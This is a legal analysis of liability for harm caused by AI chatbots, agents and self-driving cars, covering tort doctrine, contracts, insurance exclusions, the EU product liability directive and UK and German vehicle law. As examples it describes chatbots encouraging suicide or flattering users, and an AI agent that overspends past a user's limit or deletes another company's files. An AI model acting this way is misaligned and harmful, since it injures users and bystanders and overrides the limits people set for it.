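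The expert also has to test the version of the product that ordinary users see. A consumer app may add instructions, memory and filters that are missing when developers connect directly to the model through an application programming interface (API). *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. If a plaintiff's expert tests only the API, the company will probably object that no ordinary user ever saw that version.

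The developer may also have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This need not defeat a claim, because a model is a set of files that a company can store cheaply. American courts expect parties to preserve relevant evidence once they anticipate a lawsuit, and can penalise those who don't. The filters and hidden instructions around the model are harder to reconstruct, because a company may have changed them many times without keeping a complete copy of each version.

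With the log and the original software, an expert can run the proposed filter on the exact answer that injured the plaintiff, a test that is impossible in a vaccine case. If the filter catches that answer in 98 of 100 tries, the jury no longer needs to rely on the average for all users.

### Inferring a defect from the malfunction

Plaintiffs can sometimes use the accident itself as evidence, without identifying a specific defect. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a soda bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the Supreme Court of California let the jury infer negligence from the explosion. The 1998 Restatement similarly allows an inference that a product was defective when the accident is of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes.

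Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a rule for AI malfunctions within negligence law. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide or confirmed an obviously psychotic belief, the jury could find the developer careless without further proof. He suggests treating an AI's behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a crime or an intentional tort for a human, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. The rule would help families who can't find an expert because many specialists have worked for the big developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

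The inference is persuasive for behaviour that a competent developer would almost always prevent. It is much weaker for the invented dosage errors, because a quarter of them would have happened even with the check. A review of *Products Liability 2.0* in Jotwell makes a similar distinction, describing malfunction cases as those in which consumers have clear and settled expectations of how a product will perform.

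Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that the concept of malfunction could become too broad. The 1998 Restatement treats a departure from the maker's intentions as a malfunction. A developer that builds a filter to block harmful answers intends it to block all of them, so every miss would count as a malfunction, however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would instead ask whether the filter was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning.

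Geistfeld's logic is sound, but courts may not be as literal as he fears. In *Benavides*, Autopilot's failure to stop was not enough to sustain the manufacturing-defect claim. Geistfeld's solution also relies heavily on warnings, and a warning like "AI can make mistakes" gives users almost no idea which mistakes to expect.

### Whether negligence or strict liability suits AI better

Under the risk-utility test, strict product liability is close to negligence, because the plaintiff loses if no reasonable alternative design existed. Scholars disagree about whether developers should sometimes pay damages without proof that there was one.

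Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares the most advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they were careful. In later work that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that some dangerous behaviour is impossible to predict or prevent with present science, so a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a system may itself be careless. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was unpredictable. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI does in *Raine*.

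If the developer of the invented chatbot had to pay for every injury, it would owe $4 million a year without the check. With the $1 million check, it would spend $2 million in all, half of it on the five remaining victims, so it would install the check. It would not install the $5 million check, which would raise the total to $6 million. The developer would make the same two choices under a negligence rule, but the five people whom the $1 million check fails to protect would get nothing.

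That is a strong reason to favour strict liability, since those five did nothing to deserve the loss. Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers collect only part of the value their models create. If this developer earned less than $2 million from dosage questions, strict liability might lead it to stop its model from answering them, even if the answers were worth $50 million to users.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the company had been careful. This is partly right, but a company that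 expects either disaster to bankrupt it may not care what a jury would think, and Ramakrishnan concludes that disasters on this scale need regulation in advance.

Another dispute is whether courts should examine the developer's conduct or the product. One Lawfare essay favours negligence because it focuses on the people who build AI, while product liability focuses on the product's features. Another Lawfare essay argues instead for product liability alongside advance review, as with medical devices. The choice can matter when the fault was poor testing or too few human reviewers, since neither is naturally a product feature. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would miss harm from a model that a developer uses internally. Pleading both claims carries a risk, because in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) a California appeals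 court held that a jury could not find a car's design negligent after finding that it was not defective.

Several scholars reject a single liability rule for all AI. Henderson's *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) notes that an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks, and argues that existing tort law will cope better than its critics expect. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) also favors different rules for different harms. It plays down the difficulty of seeing inside a model, because a court can judge whether a design or a company's conduct was reasonable without knowing how the software reached its decision. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would replace lawsuits over some kinds of AI with a scheme like workers' compensation, but would keep existing tort and fiduciary rules for AI that gives financial or legal advice.

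Separate rules make sense for a robotaxi and a treadmill, but they are harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may give advice about a prescription, a debt and a divorce in one conversation. The parties would first have to argue about which rule applied to which answer.

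## How the loss is divided among developer, deployer, user and insurer

Several companies usually contribute to one chatbot, so a plaintiff who has proved that it was defective may still have to work out which of them should pay. Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. A contractor built it on another company's language model and switched off a safety filter because the filter blocked too many harmless questions. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can also take ibuprofen, and the chatbot says she can. The combination causes internal bleeding. A jury values her loss at $1,000,000, made up of $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $600,000 for pain and suffering.

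### Whom the customer can sue

The pharmacy is the easiest party to sue. It chose to use a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and it can't blame the chatbot any more than Air Canada could in *Moffatt*. But the injured customer would probably have to prove negligence. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb* (1985), the Supreme Court of California held that a pharmacist who fills a prescription is mainly providing a service, so strict product liability does not apply.

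The contractor never dealt with her, but a firm can owe a duty of care to strangers whom its careless work is likely to injure. Switching off a filter without checking what it had been blocking looks careless. A business is normally liable for an employee's negligence but not for an independent contractor's. Courts make exceptions for duties too important to delegate, and a court might decide that giving safe advice about medicines is one of them.

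The developer would argue that it supplied only a component, which the contractor then changed. Under the 1998 Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that kind of involvement by Google, but the developer here only sold access to its model.

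Experts could help determine who was responsible by putting the customer's question to the original model, the contractor's version with the filter restored, and the chatbot as the pharmacy ran it. If the dangerous answer appears only without the filter, most of the blame belongs to the contractor, or to the pharmacy if it approved removing the filter. Suppose the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the pharmacy, 30% to the contractor, 20% to the developer and 10% to the customer, who ignored a warning on her prescription label. No formula sets these percentages, and another jury could easily choose different ones.

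### When one defendant cannot pay

The customer's 10% share of the fault reduces her award to $900,000. If everybody can pay, the pharmacy owes $400,000, the contractor $300,000 and the developer $200,000. But the contractor might be a two-person firm with no assets and no insurance that covers the claim.

Some states make each defendant pay only its own share, as Florida did with Tesla's 33% in *Benavides*. Under joint and several liability, the customer can instead collect the whole $900,000 from any one defendant, which then has to recover the other defendants' shares. Since 1986, California has held defendants jointly liable for financial losses but made each pay only its own share of the damages for pain. The table assumes that the pharmacy and the developer split the contractor's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault.

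| Rule | Pharmacy pays | Developer pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| California's combination | $480,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| Full joint liability | $600,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

Joint liability can force a large developer to pay far more than its share because it is the only defendant with money. But limiting each defendant to its own share is harder on the customer, who loses whatever the contractor can't pay and had no say in hiring it. The pharmacy chose the contractor and could have required it to carry insurance.

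California's split does not always apply. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in the supply chain of the same defective product are jointly liable for the whole loss, including pain. The customer could therefore recover up to another $180,000 by persuading a judge that the chatbot is a product.

### How contracts move the cost

The jury decides what each company owes the customer, but the companies' contracts can shift the cost between them. The main tools are a cap on liability and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's damages and legal costs.

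The table compares four sets of terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on its model, Claude. They were still dated June 2025 when ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, captured them in October 2026. OpenAI's business agreement is the May 2025 version, its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, and Waymo's passenger terms date from October 2023.

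| | Anthropic, businesses | OpenAI, businesses | OpenAI, individuals | Waymo, passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None that answers are accurate | Service will match its documentation | None | None |
| Cap on the company's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The fare, but no cap for injuries its negligence or a defect causes |
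| Company indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing | Nothing |
| Customer indemnifies company for | Claims about inputs or prohibited uses | Claims about the customer's application, content or prohibited uses | Nothing, unless the user is a business | Many claims arising from the ride, including guests' conduct |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out |

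Both AI companies promise to protect business customers from copyright suits, but neither makes a similar promise about bodily injury, so the pharmacy would have to bear that risk itself.

OpenAI's indemnity could cost the pharmacy the most. The chatbot is the pharmacy's application, so OpenAI could ask the pharmacy to reimburse whatever OpenAI had to pay the injured customer. Under California's rule, that would raise the pharmacy's bill from $480,000 to $720,000. The pharmacy could answer that California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the active negligence of the company being indemnified. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, although its lawyers might argue that a claim over the chatbot's answer is "related to" the customer's question, which counts as an input.

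The developers' liability caps can leave the deployer paying part of the developer's share. Suppose the model is Anthropic's, the pharmacy paid $30,000 for it over the past year, and the customer collects all $360,000 of her recoverable financial losses from the pharmacy. The developer's share is $120,000, but the cap could limit the pharmacy to recovering $30,000. OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's has no such exception, but it applies only as far as the law allows, and California does not let a company cap its liability for deliberate harm.

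Arbitration can also produce inconsistent findings of fault. A jury in the customer's suit might find the developer 20% at fault, while an arbitrator hearing the pharmacy's dispute with the developer might reach a different figure.

Developers can also use their terms to argue about fault. Anthropic requires businesses to tell their users not to rely on factual answers without checking them, so a pharmacy that left out this warning would have broken its contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI could cite that against a pharmacy, but the same page has special terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, so the company would find it difficult to claim that it did not expect medical use.

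Individual users get less protection than businesses in some respects. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, and require users to indemnify the company for claims arising from their use of Claude. A California court would probably not enforce a $100 cap in a serious injury case. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before treating him. A chatbot company would reply that, unlike a hospital, it does not provide an essential service.

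Waymo is more generous about injuries, because its liability cap does not apply when its negligence or a defect causes them. But it makes account holders responsible for their guests. If a guest opens a door into a cyclist, as a passenger allegedly did to Jenifer Hanki, Waymo could try to recover part of the damages from whoever booked the ride. Other robotaxi companies have used similar terms. Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides*, for passengers who book through Uber, combines a limit on liability with an indemnity, an arbitration clause and an acceptance of the risks.

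### Why the terms do not bind a bystander

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it. The pharmacy's customer may have accepted the pharmacy's website terms, but she has no contract with the developer, so the developer's liability cap does not reduce what she can claim from the developer. If she had asked the question for her father and he had taken the ibuprofen, he would not have agreed to any terms.

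The same is true of a pedestrian hit by a Waymo. Cowan adds that Waymo's terms require court cases to be heard in Santa Clara County, but that an injured person without an account can also sue where the crash happened.

In California, an arbitration agreement generally does not bind the signer's relatives when they sue over the signer's death, because they have their own claim for what they lost. There is an exception for some medical cases.

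### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its wording describes the developer, the contractor and the pharmacy almost exactly, so none of them may use that defence.

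Under the law, the customer still has to prove negligence or a defect, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another "person or entity". Legislators clarified these remaining defences in amendments of September 2, 2025, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The pharmacy can therefore blame the contractor, but it presumably can't ask the jury to assign 30% of the fault to the chatbot, since software is neither a person nor an entity. If it could, the customer would collect less in a state where each defendant pays only for its own fault, because no one would pay the chatbot's share.

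The hardest disputes will probably be about foreseeability. A developer cannot argue that its model acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did, which can amount to nearly the same defense. This argument would not help much in the pharmacy case, because a developer could foresee that a medicines chatbot might get dangerous drug combinations wrong. It could help a developer whose model caused harm in an entirely new way.

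The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow partly because the argument it bars was already weak. Courts have long refused to let a machine's owner escape liability by blaming the machine.

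### *Mobley v. Workday*: a vendor as its customer's agent

A software vendor can also argue that its customers are responsible because they made the decisions and it only supplied a tool. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing that argument in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them, and he was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in federal court in California.

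Federal discrimination statutes mainly regulate employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that Workday's software had a discriminatory effect. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. In her view, the software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way".

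Agency law mostly makes the person giving instructions pay for what the agent does, but here it makes the agent liable. The alleged agent is the company Workday, not its software.

An agent normally acts under someone else's control. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers have a right to control Workday's software, even if they seldom use it and cannot see how the software ranks people, because they can switch features off, override a rejection or cancel the contract. Lawyers are also agents, though they use professional judgement that their clients could not direct in detail. This is a reasonable reading of agency law, but it could make almost any software vendor an agent, since almost any business can cancel its software. Chang would therefore distinguish vendors whose products influence the decision from those whose products only store or transmit data.

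Workday disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period relevant to the case. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to the law firm FMG, a ruling in June 2026 also allowed theories that the software might detect disability indirectly, for example from gaps in employment.

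On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. These differences are a serious objection to trying millions of applications together, but they do not rebut the claim of an individual applicant who can show that the software rejected him. There was no sign of a ruling on either request by early December, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

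If Workday loses, it may try to recover some of the money from employers. SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability and disputes over indemnities, and reports that the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list.

*Mobley* would add little to the pharmacy customer's case, because she can already sue the contractor and the developer for negligence without arguing that either was someone's agent. *Mobley* is more useful where a statute regulates only one kind of business, such as an employer, and a vendor performs the regulated task for that business.

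### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

The AI industry uses "agent" differently, for software that carries out tasks for a user, such as placing orders, sending emails or deleting files. The law generally treats such software as the user's tool, not as a legal agent, because it is not a legal person.

Suppose the pharmacy's customer tells an AI agent to buy one month's supply of vitamins for under $50, and it orders a year's supply for $600. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to make a contract even if no human reviews the deal. The pharmacy received an ordinary order from her account and could not have known about the $50 limit, so she probably has to pay. She would have a better argument if the agent had ordered 400 bottles, because a seller generally cannot enforce a contract when it had reason to know the order was a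 mistake.

The act also lets people cancel some transactions if they made an error while dealing with a company's automated system and the system gave them no chance to correct it. That would help her if she had mistyped the quantity on a website, but it is unclear whether it helps when her own software made the error.

Her contract with the AI company offers little help. OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 make users responsible for the actions and purchases of its agents, which it calls "dots". Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for "all Actions". Even if she proved that the agent was defective, OpenAI's liability cap might limit her recovery to a year's subscription fees. The shop also bears risk, because OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's liability to merchants at $1,000 and require merchants to indemnify the company.

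In practice, the user would first ask for a refund or dispute the charge with her bank. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the bank may argue that she authorised the agent to use the card.

These terms give AI companies little financial reason to prevent small errors, even though they can usually do so better than users can. A user can set a spending limit, but only the developer can make the agent obey it reliably. It would be fairer for the company to cover purchases that clearly break a limit it invited the user to set.

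An agent may also harm somebody outside the contract, such as by deleting another company's files from a shared folder. That company can sue the user, and AB 316 would stop a user in California from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. It can also sue the developer, and the terms of service would not limit that claim. Both claims would normally require proof of negligence or a defect, though a proposal in Congress would make developers liable for some unintended actions. Negligence law usually does not cover purely financial loss, so the company may also have to argue that deleting data damages property.

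### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so anyone can download and change them. If the pharmacy's contractor had used such a model, the developer might have received no money, had no contract beyond a standard licence and never known the pharmacy existed.

The legal position of a developer that gives away a model's weights is unsettled. Strict liability applies to businesses that sell products or distribute them commercially. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its other services may qualify, but a university laboratory probably would not. A negligence claim does not require a sale, but the plaintiff would have to show that releasing the weights was careless.

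The developer's best defence is that somebody else altered the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the design had been safe when it sold the machine. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer may have to warn of the danger of removing a guard.

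Removing a model's safety training is a similar change, and developers know that people do it. But a warning would have limited effect, because people who remove safeguards usually do so on purpose. A plaintiff could argue instead that the safeguards were too easy to remove, but *Robinson* is a strong precedent against that argument in New York. Other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable for alterations it could foresee.

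A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in published weights also can't force anyone to stop using them. That is a reason to expect the developer to test them more before release than it would a chatbot it can correct the next day.

### General liability policies that exclude AI

Most businesses ultimately look to their insurers to pay liability claims. A commercial general liability policy typically covers injuries to customers, damage to their property, and certain other wrongs such as defamation. Until recently these policies seldom mentioned AI, so a claim over a chatbot could be covered because nothing excluded it.

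In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI, each of which applies only if an insurer adds it to a policy. ISO's parent company, Verisk, said they let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July a lawyer who handles coverage disputes was seeing more insurers file with state regulators to use the exclusions.

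The pharmacy's cover would depend on which form was in its policy. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Under that form, the pharmacy would have to pay the customer itself, and probably its own lawyers too. The narrower CG 40 48, reproduced in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury, so the pharmacy would still be covered for the customer's bleeding but not for defamation by the chatbot. The third form applies to separate policies for products and completed work, which the contractor might have bought.

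Insurers and their customers will probably argue about the words "arising out of", which courts often read broadly. If a human pharmacist gave the wrong advice after reading an AI-written summary, the insurer could say the injury still arose out of AI, and the pharmacy would answer that it arose from an ordinary professional mistake.

Insurers are moving the risk into cyber policies, technology errors-and-omissions policies and standalone AI cover, according to Insurance Intel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable*. The law firm Fenwick notes that errors-and-omissions policies could already cover liability for software failures. Many of these policies exclude bodily injury, so they offer the pharmacy poor replacement cover. The pharmacy would need a professional liability policy that covers advice from software, or an AI policy that expressly includes bodily injury.

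The exclusions make sense for insurers that cannot yet estimate the risk, especially since one faulty model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once. But they make it more likely that a small contractor will be unable to pay its share of the damages. The pharmacy and the developer must then cover that share in states with joint liability, while the injured customer bears the loss in other states.

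### Motor insurers pay first

Motor insurance usually pays the victim before anyone has settled whether the software was defective. When a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) hits a pedestrian, the driver's insurer can pay her on the ordinary basis that the driver was negligent. The insurer then takes over the driver's right to claim against others (subrogation) and can pursue Tesla.

Suppose the driver's insurer pays the pedestrian $100,000, and Tesla's software was 30% to blame. Where liability is joint, the insurer could seek $30,000 from Tesla, but it would have to prove the defect, and hiring an expert to do that could cost more than it would recover. Many insurers would therefore not pursue Tesla and would raise drivers' premiums to cover the loss, so Tesla might never pay for a defect that causes many small crashes. Under Florida's rule, the insurer would owe only the driver's share of $70,000,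 and the pedestrian would have to pursue Tesla for the remaining $30,000.

Insurance also runs out quickly in serious cases. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of coverage for one person's injuries, which is 3% of a $1,000,000 loss. Someone with catastrophic injuries therefore has a strong reason to sue the manufacturer even if the driver was mostly at fault.

Waymo both develops the software and operates the cars, so there is usually nobody else to pursue unless another driver or a part such as the brakes was to blame. California requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. If a privately owned Cybercab caused harm, the owner's insurer might pay first, but it could then try to recover the whole amount from Tesla because there would be no driver to share the blame.

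American law does not generally require a business to insure a chatbot before offering it to the public. In the pharmacy case, the customer's own health insurer would probably pay first. It would cover much of the hospital bill and might then claim reimbursement from her damages.

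## Statutes that change who pays

Legislatures can replace the judge-made rules that govern most of the pharmacy example. The European Union has gone furthest, with a law that treats software as a product. European claimants will therefore not need to establish that point, which is still unsettled in the American chatbot cases.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) replaces a 1985 directive. Like strict product liability in the United States, it does not require proof of carelessness. As a directive, it requires the EU's 27 member states to write its rules into national law.

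The new rules cover products that a company first supplies in the EU after December 8, 2026. A correction moved the date from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. This will cause disputes about chatbots, because developers keep changing them. An update can bring an older product under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification", which usually means that it changes what the product does in a way the maker had not planned for and also changes or increases the danger. Putting a new model into ChatGPT might qualify, but a small bug fix would not.

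Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet, and whether or not the user pays for it. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

In the pharmacy example, the contractor that switched off the safety filter could count as a manufacturer because it substantially modified the product. The pharmacy could also count as one if it put its own name on the chatbot. The customer could recover her whole loss from any liable company, and no contract could cap her compensation. A small software firm can still have its business customer agree not to seek reimbursement from it.

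Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. This test avoids the problem in *Gaines-Tabb*, where only the fertilizer buyer's expectations counted. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and companies must allow for foreseeable misuse, including by children and by people who lose concentration, much as George McGee did when he reached for his phone.

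If a court applied the directive to *Benavides* and found Autopilot defective, Tesla would owe the victims their full loss instead of 33% of it, because a company's liability does not shrink when somebody else helped to cause the harm. Tesla could then try to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the American award, and European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering. The injured person's own fault can still reduce an award, so OpenAI could blame a user such as Adam Raine.

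Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a European claimant could not establish a defect just by pointing to OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update.

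### Proving the defect and the cause in Europe

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they get more help than before. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American lawyers are used to this kind of disclosure, but many European courts have allowed much less. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer in a case like *Raine* would therefore face that presumption if it withheld the scores from its safety filter after such an order.

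The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The lawmakers' example of such a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, as in *Escola*, so this ground would probably cover much the same obvious failures as California's consumer-expectations test.

If the claimant establishes a defect, and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. This presumption fits an overdose well if the chatbot stated too high a dose, but it is harder to apply to a suicide.

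Another presumption is meant for complex technology, including machine learning. If proving the defect or the cause would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or cause is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The directive does not define "likely". Courts in many European countries normally demand a high degree of probability, so this presumption may only bring claimants close to the American standard of more likely than not. A claimant would probably still lose if there was a 40% chance that a missing safety check caused her injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

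Finally, a developer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be weak for invented facts or flattery, which developers have known about for years, but stronger for behaviour that nobody had seen before. Member states can remove the defence. Finland's draft law does so, while Germany and at least eight other states have chosen to keep it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026).

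### Whether wrong information alone is covered

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim, not companies. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own.

A false answer that causes an injury is a harder case, because the lawmakers wrote that information is not a product and gave e-books as an example. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a severe skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The American court in *Winter*, the mushroom case, reasoned in much the same way.

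A chatbot developer could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. The claimant could reply that a person wrote the newspaper column, whereas software composes a chatbot's answer. The directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. The claimant has the better argument, because nearly everything a chatbot produces is text, and classing all of it as information would leave little point in covering chatbots. A chatbot that accurately quoted the horseradish column would be a closer case, since the software would have worked properly. No EU court appears to have decided the question.

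| Harm from an earlier case | Covered kind of harm? | What the claimant would face |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Moffatt's air fare | No, purely financial | A claim under national contract or negligence law |
| False accusations against Mark Walters or Robby Starbuck | No, reputation is not included | A claim under national defamation law |
| Scott Winters' embolism, Bowen Wan's death | Yes | A dispute over whether the answers were only information |
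| Adam Raine's death | Yes | The same dispute, and a harder one over cause |
| The Key Largo crash | Yes | Proof that Autopilot was defective |
| A company's files deleted by an AI agent | No, the claimant is a company | A claim under national contract or negligence law |

### Late national laws, and the directive that the EU dropped

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the new rules. Reed Smith found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules would apply to apps and AI systems from December 9.

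Other countries will miss the deadline. Five days before it, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In the summer, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. A person injured in a country that missed the deadline would therefore have to ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

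In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the EU's lawmakers to agree on it. Critics of the proposal thought the new product rules were enough.

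Those rules do not help someone who loses money or a job opportunity because a business used AI carelessly. That person must prove fault under national law, without the new presumptions. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed these gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as calls for a new proposal grew. Many people with small losses would not sue even with easier rules of proof.

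### The UK's insurer-first rule for self-driving cars

The UK has left the EU, so the directive does not apply there. For cars, UK law treats who is responsible for the driving separately from who pays the victim.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. A person in the driver's seat who may have to take over is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, such as running a red light. That person must still respond to a request to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A car that needs nobody to take over must have a licensed operator.

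This immunity covers criminal offences, not damages. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay when a car that is driving itself causes or partly causes an accident. The injured person, who can be the person in the driver's seat, does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer, but has to prove its case under the ordinary liability rules.

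If *Hanki* had happened in Britain, the cyclist could therefore have avoided most of the argument about Waymo's software, but she would still have had to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer might have disputed that, because both cars had stopped or were stopping to let passengers out. The British rule would not have helped in *Benavides*, because Autopilot would not qualify as self-driving.

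The 2024 act also makes it a crime to market a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself, or to hide safety information from the regulator. These rules address the disputes over Tesla's product names and Cruise's incomplete crash reports more directly than a damages suit could.

Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. The 2027 date still appears to be the target.

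### Germany's liability of the vehicle's keeper

German law makes the keeper of a vehicle pay for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody drove carelessly. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own benefit, usually the registered owner. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. A software fault would not qualify. Keepers must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

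Germany's rule that a vehicle's keeper is liable without fault predates computers, but it suits driverless cars well because it doesn't depend on a human driver's mistake. Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The keeper's liability without fault for death and injury is normally capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million when an automated system is driving. To recover more, a victim has to prove fault or a product defect.

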